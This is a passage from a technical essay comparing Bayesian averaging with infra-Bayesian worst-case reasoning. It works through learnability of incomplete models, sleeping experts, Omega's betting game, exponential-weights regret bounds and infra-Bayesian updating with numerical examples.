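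Such prices exist even for gamblers that react to the price. Suppose a gambler trades tickets that pay 1 if the next bit is a one. At price p it buys s(p) tickets, where s is continuous and a negative value means selling. Its profit is s(p)(x − p), where x is the bit. If the gambler still buys at a price of 1, the forecaster sets that price, and the gambler can't gain. The same holds if it still sells at a price of 0. Otherwise the gambler buys at 0 and sells at 1, so by continuity it does neither at some price in between. The argument doesn't cover a gambler that jumps from buying to selling at exactly 1/2, which is why bets must be continuous. Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to extend the argument to bets on the whole future sequence.

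To handle infinitely many gamblers, the forecaster limits each one's budget, adds up their bets with shrinking weights, and treats the total as one gambler. Because this combined gambler never profits and each gambler's losses are limited, no gambler can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

Each incomplete model then gets its own gamblers. If the current forecast lies outside the model's convex set, then by a standard theorem of geometry there is a bet whose expected payoff under every distribution in the set exceeds its price under the forecast. For example, if a ticket on x₄ copying x₃ costs 0.8, the gambler buys it and gains 0.2, whichever completion of the copying rule is true.

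The model's convexity matters here. If the model contained only two distributions and the forecast were their average, the price of every bet would be the average of its two expected payoffs, so no bet could be favourable under both.

The gambler makes such a bet whenever the forecast is more than ε from the set and the gambler's earlier bets are nearly settled. Its expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of what it risks. If it kept making sizeable bets forever, it would win an unlimited amount with probability 1, which the market rules out. So the forecast must end up within ε of the set. If there is one gambler for each model and each of ε = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the forecast converges to every true model on the list.

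Kosoy measures the distance between forecasts with the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric*, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the largest difference between two forecasts' expected payoffs across all bets whose payoffs are bounded and change little between similar sequences. In the copying-bits example, the distance between two sequences is 1 if they differ at the next bit, 1/2 if they first differ one bit later, 1/4 one bit after that, and so on. The payoff of a bet on the bit ten places after the next one can therefore vary by only about a thousandth.

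The count must restart from the present at each step. If it always started from the first bit, any two forecasts that agreed with a long history would be close together, and the theorem would hold for every forecaster.

This convergence is weaker than the merging that follows from a grain of truth. For any fixed k, the forecaster's probability that the kth pair ahead will match tends to 1. But after n bits, the forecaster may still be certain that the rule will break somewhere beyond the next n pairs.

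The larger difficulty for a defender of averaging is that this forecaster isn't a Bayesian mixture. Its forecasts are market prices, which a fixed-point theorem guarantees to exist. Kosoy sets aside how much computation it takes to find them, and the learnability theorem gives no rate of convergence. That theorem therefore proves that partial rules can be learned, but not that averaging over complete hypotheses learns them.

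### The comparison hypothesis

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a result about a mixture ξ. The argument uses a comparison hypothesis ν, built from ξ, that follows the rule wherever the rule determines the next bit and copies ξ's forecast everywhere else.

Now compare their log losses on a sequence that obeys the copying rule. On the odd bits they are equal, because the forecasts are the same. On the even bits ν loses nothing. The difference between the two totals is therefore exactly ξ's loss on the even bits. If ξ contains ν with weight w, the log(1/w) bound applies to that difference, so

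Σ log₂(1/ξ's probability for the copy) ≤ log₂(1/w), summed over all even bits.

Suppose w is 2^(−100). Each time ξ gives the copy a probability below 0.9, ξ loses more than 0.152 bits, so this can happen at most 657 times, whatever values the odd bits take.

With ν in the class, the odd bits don't affect how ν compares with the mixture. They did affect the comparison between P and Q, whose losses on those bits differed. The argument works even against the contrarian device, which sets each odd bit against the forecast. The mixture may keep losing at least a bit on every odd position, but it still learns that the next bit will be a copy.

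Getting ν into the class is difficult because computing ν requires computing ξ, and an ordinary Solomonoff mixture is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Lattimore and colleagues therefore needed a different proof. Kusum instead uses the hypotheses that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. This class contains a predictor ξ that dominates every member, so it also contains any hypothesis that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts.

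Kusum's main theorem covers rules that only restrict the probability of the next bit. For every such rule and every distribution μ that satisfies it,

2 E_μ[Σ_t d_t²] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) ln 2.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- l and u are computable functions that give, for each history, the lowest and highest probability of a one that the rule allows. For the copying rule, both equal the last bit when the next position is even. When it is odd, l is 0 and u is 1, which is no restriction.
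- d_t is the distance between ξ's forecast of the t-th bit and the interval from l to u. It is zero when the forecast lies inside.
- E_μ is the expected value under μ, which may be any completion of the rule, computable or not.
- K(l, u) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both functions.
- C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the programming language, but not on the rule or on μ.
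- ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms.

The sum runs over all time steps and has a finite expected value, so d_t tends to zero with probability 1. If K(l, u) + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. As with the choice of reference machine, a large C would make the bound useless for a long time.

In the proof, ν keeps ξ's forecast if it lies inside the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearest endpoint. Suppose the rule is that the next bit is a one with probability at least 0.6, and ξ forecasts 0.5. Then ν forecasts 0.6. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected log loss of ν is 0.0201 lower than that of ξ (in natural logarithms), and if it is 0.8, the difference is 0.101. The difference is at least 2d_t², which is 0.02 here, for every true probability the rule allows. By dominance, these gains can't add up to more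 than (K(l, u) + C) ln 2, and the theorem follows.

The comparison hypothesis ν plays the same role as Kosoy's gamblers. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and bets at ξ's prices so that each step multiplies its capital by ν's probability for what happened divided by ξ's. After any history, its capital equals ν's probability for that history divided by ξ's, and by dominance this ratio never exceeds 1/w. A Bayesian mixture therefore already limits the winnings of every gambler whose strategy corresponds to one of its hypotheses.

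Kusum uses the same method to show that ξ is calibrated in a weighted sense on every sequence. If ξ's forecasts fall between 0.6 and 0.7 often enough, the frequency of ones on those occasions, with less weight for forecasts near the ends of the range, gets arbitrarily close to that range. But calibration alone wouldn't be enough to learn the copying rule, because errors on even bits could cancel errors on odd bits that received the same forecast.

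For this oracle-based predictor, a special case of the theorem answers the question that Lattimore and colleagues left open. If each even bit is a copy with probability 0.9, the predicted probability of a copy tends to 0.9. Kusum says the question remains unresolved for the ordinary normalised mixture.

The price is the oracle, which no program can compute. The theorem also covers less than Kosoy's in some respects. Its rules are intervals for the probability of the next bit, or of an event within the next m bits, such as at least one of the next ten bits being a one. For an m-bit event the bound becomes

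m(K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) ln 2,

where K is now the length of a program that specifies m, the events and the limits. It grows with m, so it gives no guarantee for events that depend on the entire future, such as the rule holding forever.

### Experts that abstain

An agent with a finite list of hypotheses doesn't need an oracle. Researchers in online learning, who study forecasts of arbitrary sequences, reached a similar construction in the 1990s. They call each hypothesis an *expert*. Avrim Blum introduced experts that may abstain, and *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, by Freund, Schapire and colleagues, then gave a general method for combining them. An expert is awake when it makes a forecast and asleep when it abstains. One application is sorting news articles by topic. Each expert is assigned a word and wakes when that word appears in an article. Most words are relevant to only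 a few articles.

The question is how to average over experts when some of them make no forecast. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, treat each sleeping expert as if it agreed with the mixture, an idea they credit to *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009). This looks circular, because the mixture's forecast is an average that includes the sleeping experts. But the equation has exactly one solution. If the awake experts have total weight a and average forecast q, the mixture's forecast p must satisfy

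p = aq + (1 − a)p,

so p = q. The agent averages the awake experts and ignores the others.

This fills the gaps in every expert, so the agent can apply Bayes' rule as usual. A sleeping expert's prediction matches the mixture's, so its weight doesn't change. An expert's log loss therefore differs from the mixture's only on the rounds when it is awake. If the expert's prior weight is w, the mixture's total loss over those rounds exceeds the expert's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a prior weight of 1%, this is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however many rounds the expert is awake. The bound holds for every sequence, even if an adversary decides when each expert is awake.

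This is the same comparison hypothesis without the oracle. The agent doesn't need to compute the completed expert separately, because it takes the expert's missing forecasts from the mixture it is already computing.

With this construction, the mixture learns the copying rule despite Q. Suppose Q has 99% of the weight and an expert R has 1%. R gives probability 1 to a copy on each even bit and sleeps on the odd bits. On each even bit, the weight of Q relative to R is multiplied by 0.7. After eleven pairs, the mixture's probability for a copy passes 0.8, so the agent accepts the bet that it would otherwise decline forever. After thirty pairs, the probability is 0.999.

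If R instead filled in the odd bits with fair coin tosses, it would do worse than Q in the long run. Its expected log loss would be 1 bit per pair against Q's 0.984, even though its rule always holds. This helps the case for averaging, because it means that a suitable way of filling in the free features can prevent the failure.

The agent can also split P and Q. It gives weight 1/4 to each of four experts: P on even bits, P on odd bits, Q on even bits and Q on odd bits. The best two together have an expected loss of 0.484 bits per pair, compared with 0.920 for the best combination that stacking could find for whole pairs. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best two by at most 4 bits. But the agent has to think of separating even bits from odd ones. It can list many possible rules with little extra log loss, since with a million equally weighted experts, the bound grows by at most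 20 bits for each expert in the combination being compared. The bound doesn't cover rules that aren't on the list.

Experts that are right only some of the time can be useful in the same way. Koolen and colleagues combine copies of each hypothesis that are active on different schedules, and they prove a bound that grows slowly with the number of times the best hypothesis changes. When the odd bits come in runs of doubling length, the first twenty runs contain 1,048,575 bits, and Laplace's rule has a log loss of about 963,000 bits on them. The method of Koolen and colleagues, with just the two hypotheses "always one" and "always zero", has a log loss of at most about 1,050 bits, without being told in advance when the runs change.

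The method is also used in practice. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies it to weather forecasts. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes its use in building predictors that must be accurate for each of many groups.

Kosoy points out that her theorem is more general than this framework, even for the next observation. A sleeping expert abstains on whole observations, but an incomplete model can restrict part of one. For example, if each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the model may require it to be odd without specifying whether it will be 1 or 3.

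### Forecasts and decisions

These guarantees all concern forecasts, but a decision may depend on something the rule doesn't predict. An agent that has learned to predict every even bit still has to choose between A and B when U is the next odd bit. Its probability for that bit comes from the rest of its prior, as before.

A sleeping expert also doesn't help the harbour master who stays with A and never learns that B attracts ships. Suppose a ship arrives every day he takes B, so B is worth 1 a day, and one expert predicts exactly this but sleeps on days when he takes A. If that expert has a prior weight of 1% and the others lead him to value B at 0.5, he takes A every day and the expert never wakes. The log-loss bound still holds, because there are no rounds to count a loss on, but he gives up 0.4 a day forever.

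## Can an adversary exploit an agent that averages?

The log(1/w) bound protects a mixture's forecasts against an adversary as long as one of its hypotheses forecasts well. But an agent that bets on its forecasts is more vulnerable, because an opponent who can predict its bets may also be able to choose which bets to offer. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents a game in which a Bayesian accepts such an opponent's bets and loses money.

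### Omega's two questions

The opponent is Omega, a character from decision theory who predicts other agents very well. The game has two yes-no questions, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally probable. Omega knows the answers, predicts how the player would bet on each question, and then asks one of the questions. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. A winning bet pays 1.1 and a losing bet costs 1.

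Bob is a Bayesian. He has a single joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet doesn't affect the answer. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2. Betting on that side appears to be worth at least 1.1/2 − 1/2 = 0.05, so he always bets. Suppose he would bet on yes for both questions:

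| Answers (probability 1/4 each) | Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | either | 1.1 |
| yes, no | the second | −1 |
| no, yes | the first | −1 |
| no, no | either | −1 |

His expected payoff is 1.1/4 − 3/4 = −0.475. Any other pair of bets has the same expected payoff, because he is right about both questions with probability 1/4. With ten questions to choose from, there is a 99.9% chance that Omega could find one he gets wrong.

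Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the four pairs of answers are equally probable, however Omega's choice of question depends on the answers. If she bets on both questions, then whichever answers she bets on, the set includes a distribution under which Omega asks a question she gets wrong whenever there is one. Betting on both is therefore worth −0.475 at worst. Betting on only one is worth −0.5 at worst, because under some distribution in the set Omega asks that question exactly when she is wrong. She refuses to bet, because refusing is worth 0 under every distribution.

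Gelb calls Omega's scheme a Dutch book, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees a net loss. Omega's scheme doesn't guarantee one, because Bob still wins a quarter of his bets. He has about an 8% chance of being ahead after ten rounds, though less than one in a million after a hundred. More importantly, the bookmaker in a classical Dutch book needs to know only the agent's odds, so the loss shows that the agent's beliefs are inconsistent. Omega also has to know the answers, and Bob loses because his beliefs about Omega are wrong, even though they are consistent.

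### A Bayesian who suspects Omega

Bob could have considered the possibility that Omega was cheating. Suppose he gives a weight of 1% to the hypothesis that Omega asks whichever question he gets wrong, which means that he wins 1/4 of his bets. He gives the other 99% to the hypothesis that Omega's choice has nothing to do with his bets, which means that he wins 1/2. If *h* is the current weight of the cheating hypothesis, a bet is worth

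0.05(1 − *h*) − 0.475*h*,

which is negative once *h* exceeds 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5%.

Each loss multiplies the odds of cheating by 3/2, and each win halves them. Bob stops when the odds have risen from 1:99 to 2:19, a factor of about 10.4. If Omega does cheat, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 0.131 a round on average, so Bob stops after about 18 rounds, having lost about 8.5. Six losses in a row at the start would also stop him.

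Gelb anticipates this kind of reply and says that Bob would have to give up his assumption about causality and accept an odd causal structure. But under the cheating hypothesis, Bob's bet doesn't have to change the answer. The answer tends to be no when he bets on yes, and yes when he bets on no, because Omega's prediction of the bet determines which question he hears. It seems reasonable to suspect this of an opponent who predicts bets before choosing questions.

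Bob does have to treat his bets as a policy that Omega has already predicted. If he instead takes the prediction as fixed, he will reason that if he was going to bet yes on a question, the answer is probably no. He will then switch to no, and Omega will have predicted the switch. If he does treat his bets as a policy, the damage in Gelb's example comes from a hypothesis missing from his prior, not from averaging itself.

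If Omega is honest, Bob's suspicion can make him miss out on money. The probability that an unlucky run pushes the weight he gives to cheating above 9.5% is between 6% and 10%. If that happens, he gives up a profitable bet and collects no further evidence that could change his mind.

### An Omega that adapts

An Omega that knows Bob's prior can do better by cheating less often. If it lets Bob win about 37% of the rounds, the effects of his wins and losses on the weight of the cheating hypothesis cancel out on average. Omega then takes about 0.22 a round instead of 0.475. If Omega lets Bob win slightly more often than that, the weight tends to zero, and Bob keeps betting and losing forever unless an early losing streak pushes the weight over the threshold.

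So adding one hypothesis isn't enough. Bob now has two hypotheses about how often he wins, 1/4 and 1/2, and both are false. This is misspecification again, except that an opponent now chooses the data.

Bob does much better if he averages over every possible win rate. Suppose his prior is equivalent to having seen 2*k* imaginary rounds, half of which he won. After *s* wins in *n* rounds, he estimates his chance of winning as (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + 2*k*), and he bets as long as this is at least 1/2.1. Rearranged, the condition is

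2.1*s* − *n* ≥ −0.1*k*.

The left side is his total winnings so far, so he stops betting once he has lost more than 0.1*k*. His total loss therefore cannot exceed 0.1*k* + 1, whatever Omega does.

A smaller *k* limits how much Bob can lose, but makes him more likely to eventually abandon a profitable bet if Omega is honest. With *k* = 50, he can lose at most 6, but the chance of abandoning a profitable bet is about 60%. With *k* = 500, that chance falls to about 1%, but he can lose up to 51. These figures assume that he considers only the next bet and ignores what he might learn from it. They also assume fixed stakes. If Omega could raise the stakes after a series of generous rounds, a good record on small bets would offer Bob little protection.

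### Sequences that contradict the forecast

Bob is protected only if he can refuse, but an agent often has to act. The contrarian device from the copying-bits example, which sets each odd bit contrary to what the agent forecasts, shows how badly a deterministic agent can do when it can't refuse.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for formal rules of inductive inference. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. If a forecasting method is computable, a program can run the method, write down a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method's forecasts never converge to the correct bits. So no computable method can learn every computable sequence. An agent can't avoid this by adding the program to its prior,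 because that would change its forecasts and therefore the sequence.

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster is certain of being *calibrated*, meaning that in the long run it will rain on 30% of the days for which the forecast probability of rain is 30%. Dawid wondered whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence, and Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. For any prior, one can describe weather in which rain has a probability of 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3, and a probability of 0.3 whenever the forecast is 0.7. Even after noticing this pattern, the forecaster can't simply adjust its forecasts to match, because they have to follow from its original prior by Bayes' rule.

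We can also count the damage in mistakes. If an adversary always chooses the opposite of a deterministic agent's guess, the agent is wrong in all *T* rounds. But if one expert always guesses 1 and another always guesses 0, one of them is wrong at most *T*/2 times, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) points out. The gap widens with more actions. Suppose there are ten actions, and each round the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the action the agent is about to take and 0 to the others. The agent's total loss is *T*, while the best fixed action has a total loss of at most *T*/10. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states the result for any number of actions. It applies to every deterministic agent, including one that plans for the worst case.

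### Randomised exponential weights

The standard defence is to choose at random. *Regret* measures how much worse an agent does than some benchmark, which here is the best single expert in hindsight. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, describe a method that keeps regret small on every sequence. Suppose there are *N* experts and each loses between 0 and 1 in each round:

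1. The agent starts with equal weights.
2. In each round, it picks an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and does what that expert recommends.
3. It then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

With a learning rate of 1 and log loss, step 3 is Bayes' rule. The method therefore updates much as a Bayesian does, but it usually learns more slowly and chooses at random instead of taking the action with the highest expected payoff.

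To see why this works, consider the total weight without rescaling. If the best expert's total loss is L*, its weight alone is e^(−ηL*)/*N*, so the total can't be lower than that. But a round in which the agent's expected loss is *h* multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−η*h* + η²/8). After *T* rounds, these two facts together imply that

expected regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The best choice of η is √(8 ln *N*/*T*), which makes the bound √(*T* ln *N*/2). For 10,000 rounds and ten experts, η is about 0.043, and the agent makes at most 107 more mistakes in expectation than the best expert. The adversary can make the agent likely to err only by making the experts that hold most of the weight err, and those experts then lose weight.

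An agent that always follows the expert with the best record has no such protection. de Rooij and colleagues give an example with two experts, whose losses are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. After the first round, the expert with the best record always loses 1 in the next round. Over *T* rounds, the agent therefore loses almost *T*, while each expert loses only about *T*/2.

A deterministic agent can get a weaker guarantee by taking a weighted vote. If the best of ten experts makes 3,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the bounds in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* limit a deterministic agent to about 6,330 mistakes, and an agent using randomised exponential weights to an expected 3,107 at most.

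An agent also doesn't need to randomise if it can average its actions as well as its beliefs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the averaged form of exponential weights has a regret bound that holds on every sequence without any randomness. This form works for losses where a compromise does no worse than the average of the options, but a yes-or-no choice generally needs the randomised form. In Omega's game, Bob could compromise by putting half his stake on yes and half on no, if the rules allowed it. He would then win 0.55 and lose 0.5 in every round, for a certain gain of 0.05. Omega profits only because Bob must pick one side and Omega can predict which.

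A bet decided by a coin toss that Omega can't predict is right with probability 1/2 whichever question Omega asks, so it has the same expected payoff, 0.05. Normally a Bayesian has no reason to randomise, because the expected payoff of a random choice is only an average of the options' payoffs. But if Bob gives the cheating hypothesis any weight, the coin toss beats any fixed policy, because it is worth 0.05 under both of his hypotheses, while a fixed policy loses 0.475 under one of them. Ingrid would also toss a coin, because it would raise her worst case from 0 to 0.05. Gelb's contrast between Bob and Ingrid therefore holds only if Bob doesn't suspect Omega and the game doesn't allow private randomness.

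### Randomness the opponent cannot read

The regret bound assumes that the adversary fixes each round's losses before learning the agent's random choice. *Online Learning* (2019) allows the adversary to know earlier random choices, but not the current one. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) calls algorithms that depend on this secrecy *weak* learners, because their guarantees don't cover an adversary who knows the current choice. If Omega can predict that choice, for example because it knows the seed of a pseudo-random generator, the agent is in effect deterministic again.

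For calibration, a forecaster can be slightly imprecise instead of randomizing. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) let the forecaster give two nearby probabilities, such as 0.25 and 0.35, instead of one. The judge records the forecast as 0.35 if it rains and 0.25 if it stays dry.

If any single value already has a good enough record, the forecaster gives that value alone. Otherwise it gives a pair of neighbouring values where it has rained too often at the lower value and too rarely at the higher one. The adversary then helps the forecaster whichever weather it chooses, because a dry day improves the record at the lower value and rain improves the record at the higher one.

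With ten possible values and a tolerance of 0.05, the calibration error exceeds the tolerance by at most 10/*T* after *T* days, which is 0.01 after 1,000 days. No randomised forecaster that gives single probabilities can guarantee that its error will shrink faster than 1/√*T*. But the faster rate comes partly from judging the forecasts more leniently, and it doesn't help an agent that has to bet on one side.

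### Environments that react to the agent's actions

The regret bound compares the agent with experts who face the same losses the agent faced. This comparison makes sense if the agent's earlier actions don't affect later losses, but it can be badly misleading if the environment reacts to them.

Suppose a harbour master decides each day whether to dredge the channel. Dredging costs 0.2, while leaving the silt costs nothing today but 0.5 tomorrow. Whatever he did the day before, dredging today costs 0.2 more than not dredging. If he uses exponential weights, he therefore shifts towards not dredging and ends up paying 0.5 a day. His regret looks low because, given the silt left by his own choices, dredging appears to cost 0.7 a day. If he had dredged every day, he would have paid only 0.2 a day.

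Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the agent's actions. Ordinary regret compares the agent's loss with the loss it would have had if it had secretly played different actions while the adversary kept reacting to the original ones. An algorithm could even keep its regret low by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", that is, by provoking the adversary into punishing every action equally.

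*Policy regret* compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by following the best fixed alternative from the start, given how the adversary would have reacted to that alternative. The harbour master's policy regret is about 0.3 a day, or 3,000 over 10,000 days.

No agent can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that picks an action the agent might take in the first round. If the agent takes it, the adversary imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it imposes no loss. With two actions, the agent takes one of them first with a probability of at least 1/2, so by picking that action the adversary can make it lose about 5,000 in expectation over 10,000 rounds. The agent's ordinary regret is zero, because no later action would have changed its losses. This result applies to every way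 of choosing actions, including worst-case planning.

An adversary can also exploit an algorithm's probabilities without seeing its random choices. One of their examples uses EXP3, a version of exponential weights for agents that learn only the loss of the action they took. The adversary repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. With two actions, the probabilities converge to 1/2 each, so EXP3 keeps losing about 1/2 a round. If an agent always took the same action, its total loss would grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because each loss would lower that action's probability in the adversary's calculation, and therefore its later losses.

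The agent can do better if the adversary reacts only to its last few actions. Arora and colleagues make the agent repeat each action for a batch of rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. Most of that average reflects the environment's reaction to the repeated action. If the harbour master uses batches of 40 days, his average daily loss is at most 0.2125 when he dredges and at least 0.4875 when he leaves the silt, so he learns to dredge. However, batching slows learning. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, their bound on policy regret grows as *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* for ordinary regret.

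A Bayesian who plans ahead doesn't need batches if one of his hypotheses is that silt carries over to the next day. He compares whole policies under that hypothesis and can see that dredging every day is cheaper. This is an advantage of averaging over models of the environment instead of over experts' past losses, but he again has to include the right hypothesis.

### Exploiting a credal set

An opponent who knows an agent's credal set can use that knowledge too. If the set includes the opponent's behaviour, the worst-case value already allows for it, so the agent's expected payoff can't fall below that value, though the opponent may be able to keep it that low. Suppose Ingrid has no private coin. A rival can stop her from betting just by persuading her that Omega might be choosing the questions, and she then gives up 0.05 a round if the choice is actually random. A smaller set makes her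 harder to deter, but it can leave her as exploitable as Bob. If she is sure that Omega cheats with a probability of at most 5% in each round, the worst-case value of betting is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.475, or about 0.024, so she bets, and an Omega that always cheats takes 0.475 a round from her.

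## What does planning for the worst completion guarantee, and what does it cost?

Ingrid's credal set protected her from Omega only as long as it included Omega's actual behavior. Worst-case planning always depends on this condition. Let C be the credal set, and let V be the *maximin value*, the highest worst-case expected payoff that any policy achieves over C. If the true distribution is in C, the maximin policy has an expected payoff of at least V, because V is its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in C.

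Unlike the log(1/w) bound, this guarantee concerns payoffs, and it holds from the first decision because it doesn't depend on learning. It also covers completions that no program can compute.

Small errors in C lower the guarantee only slightly. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and some member of C gives every event a probability within ε of the true one, the agent's expected payoff is still at least V − ε. But ε can become large over a long history. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of producing something the model rules out, the chance that this happens at least once is 63%.

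### Giving up independence

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead to worst-case planning. Their agent ranks *acts*, which assign a lottery with known odds to each possible state of the world. As in expected-utility theory, the ranking is complete and consistent, has no sudden jumps, and never puts an act below one that is worse in every state.

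The ordinary theory adds the *independence* axiom. If an agent prefers act f to act g, it must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, for any third act h. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced this with *certainty independence*, which requires this only when h yields the same lottery in every state. They also added *uncertainty aversion*, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two acts to like a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. Apart from a technical condition, the agents that satisfy these axioms are exactly those that maximise their worst-case expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions.

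Ellsberg's urn shows why a worst-case agent can't satisfy full independence. The agent values a bet on red at 1/3 and a bet on blue at 0. If a fair coin decides between each of these bets and a bet on yellow, the red-or-yellow gamble is worth 1/6 at worst, when there are no yellow marbles. The blue-or-yellow gamble is worth 1/3 however the other sixty marbles are divided. The agent's preference reverses because the bet on yellow hedges the bet on blue, which a fixed payment couldn't do.

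The theorem doesn't determine which set an agent should use. An agent with a needlessly wide set satisfies the axioms just as well as one whose set fits its evidence. A defender of averaging can also keep full independence and treat uncertainty aversion as a taste that rationality doesn't require.

### Weights between models, worst cases within them

If an agent put all its uncertainty into one credal set, the set would usually be far too wide. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore averages across its incomplete models and takes the worst case only within each one. Suppose the harbour master gives weight 0.8 to a model on which U is good with probability at least 0.9, and weight 0.2 to a model that leaves U open. He values B at 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.748 and chooses it. If he took the worst case over both models together, he would value B at 0.1 and choose A.

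The weights also keep remote disasters from dominating his decisions. If a storm wrecks the port whatever he does in one of his models, that model adds the same amount to the value of every action and can't affect his choice. If he could do something useful before the storm, the model would influence him in proportion to its weight. But if he included the storm in a single credal set without assigning it a probability, he might spend every day preparing for it.

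It may seem odd that the agent assigns probabilities to its incomplete models but not to the completions of each model. In an online discussion of Gelb's introduction to credal sets, a reader asked Kosoy what justifies a probability distribution over incomplete models if the agent uses them because the truth lies outside its hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the class of incomplete models probably still contains a non-trivial one that is a coarse version of the truth. One could start with a simplicity prior over complete descriptions of the world that are too complex to use, and replace each description with a manageable incomplete model that it satisfies. Each incomplete model would then inherit the weight of the descriptions it replaces.

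This is a good answer to the grain-of-truth problem, because a coarse model can be true even when every complete hypothesis in reach is false. It helps less with the arbitrariness of priors, since the simplicity prior still depends on the choice of reference machine.

Kosoy also described a way to use the weights without treating them as degrees of belief. If an agent's average regret over its models, weighted by the prior, is at most *r*, its regret under a model with weight *w* is at most *r*/*w*. On this view, the weights determine how much regret the agent will tolerate under each model, and it tolerates more under complex models because they are harder to learn.

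### Updating without contradicting the plan

An agent that gives up independence can no longer update in the obvious way. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has no probabilities for which of two environments it is in:

- In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

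Before the toss, its four possible plans have these expected rewards:

| If heads, say | If tails, say | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" in either case. If the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately by Bayes' rule, saying "heads" yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0 and 1. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

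If REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" when the coin lands heads, the updated agent is no longer indifferent. It says "heads", which has a worst case of 0.1, even though the plan of saying "heads" on heads and "tails" on tails has a worst case of only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for always saying "tails".

The separate updates go wrong because they discard what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Since it planned to say "tails" in that case, this part of its expected reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. In the original example, adding it back gives:

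- "heads": min(0.5 + 0.5, 0 + 0.25) = min(1, 0.25) = 0.25
- "tails": min(0 + 0.5, 0.5 + 0.25) = min(0.5, 0.75) = 0.5

The agent therefore says "tails", as planned. An agent that averages can ignore the other branch, because that branch adds the same amount to the value of both actions. For a worst-case agent, the amount differs between environments, so the other branch can act as a hedge, like the bet on yellow.

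The full infra-Bayesian update rule does this bookkeeping with two additions to each distribution, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain. A scale records how probable the distribution made the observations so far, and an offset records the expected payoff from histories that the observations have ruled out. After heads, COPY has scale 0.5 and offset 0.5, while REVERSE HEADS has scale 0.5 and offset 0.25. The agent values an action at

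min (scale × expected payoff from now on + offset),

where the minimum is over the distributions. If there is only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

Private randomness doesn't remove the need for this. If the agent can toss a coin of its own, its best plan is to say "heads" a quarter of the time when the first coin lands heads, and always "tails" otherwise, which guarantees 0.625. After separate updates, it would say "heads" half the time, and the guarantee for the whole plan would fall to 0.5.

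To stay consistent, the agent has to keep track of what it would have done, and the reward it would have received, in situations that never arose. It can avoid this by choosing its whole policy in advance, but then it has to plan for every possible history at the start.

### Learning which model is true

The maximin guarantee takes the credal set as given. Learning theorists ask whether an agent that starts with a list of incomplete models can do nearly as well as if it knew which one was true. They usually measure the agent's regret against the true model's maximin value.

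In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied an agent that chooses an action in each round and observes an outcome. Each model assigns a credal set to each action. Nature may then pick any distribution from the set that the true model assigns to the chosen action, and this choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

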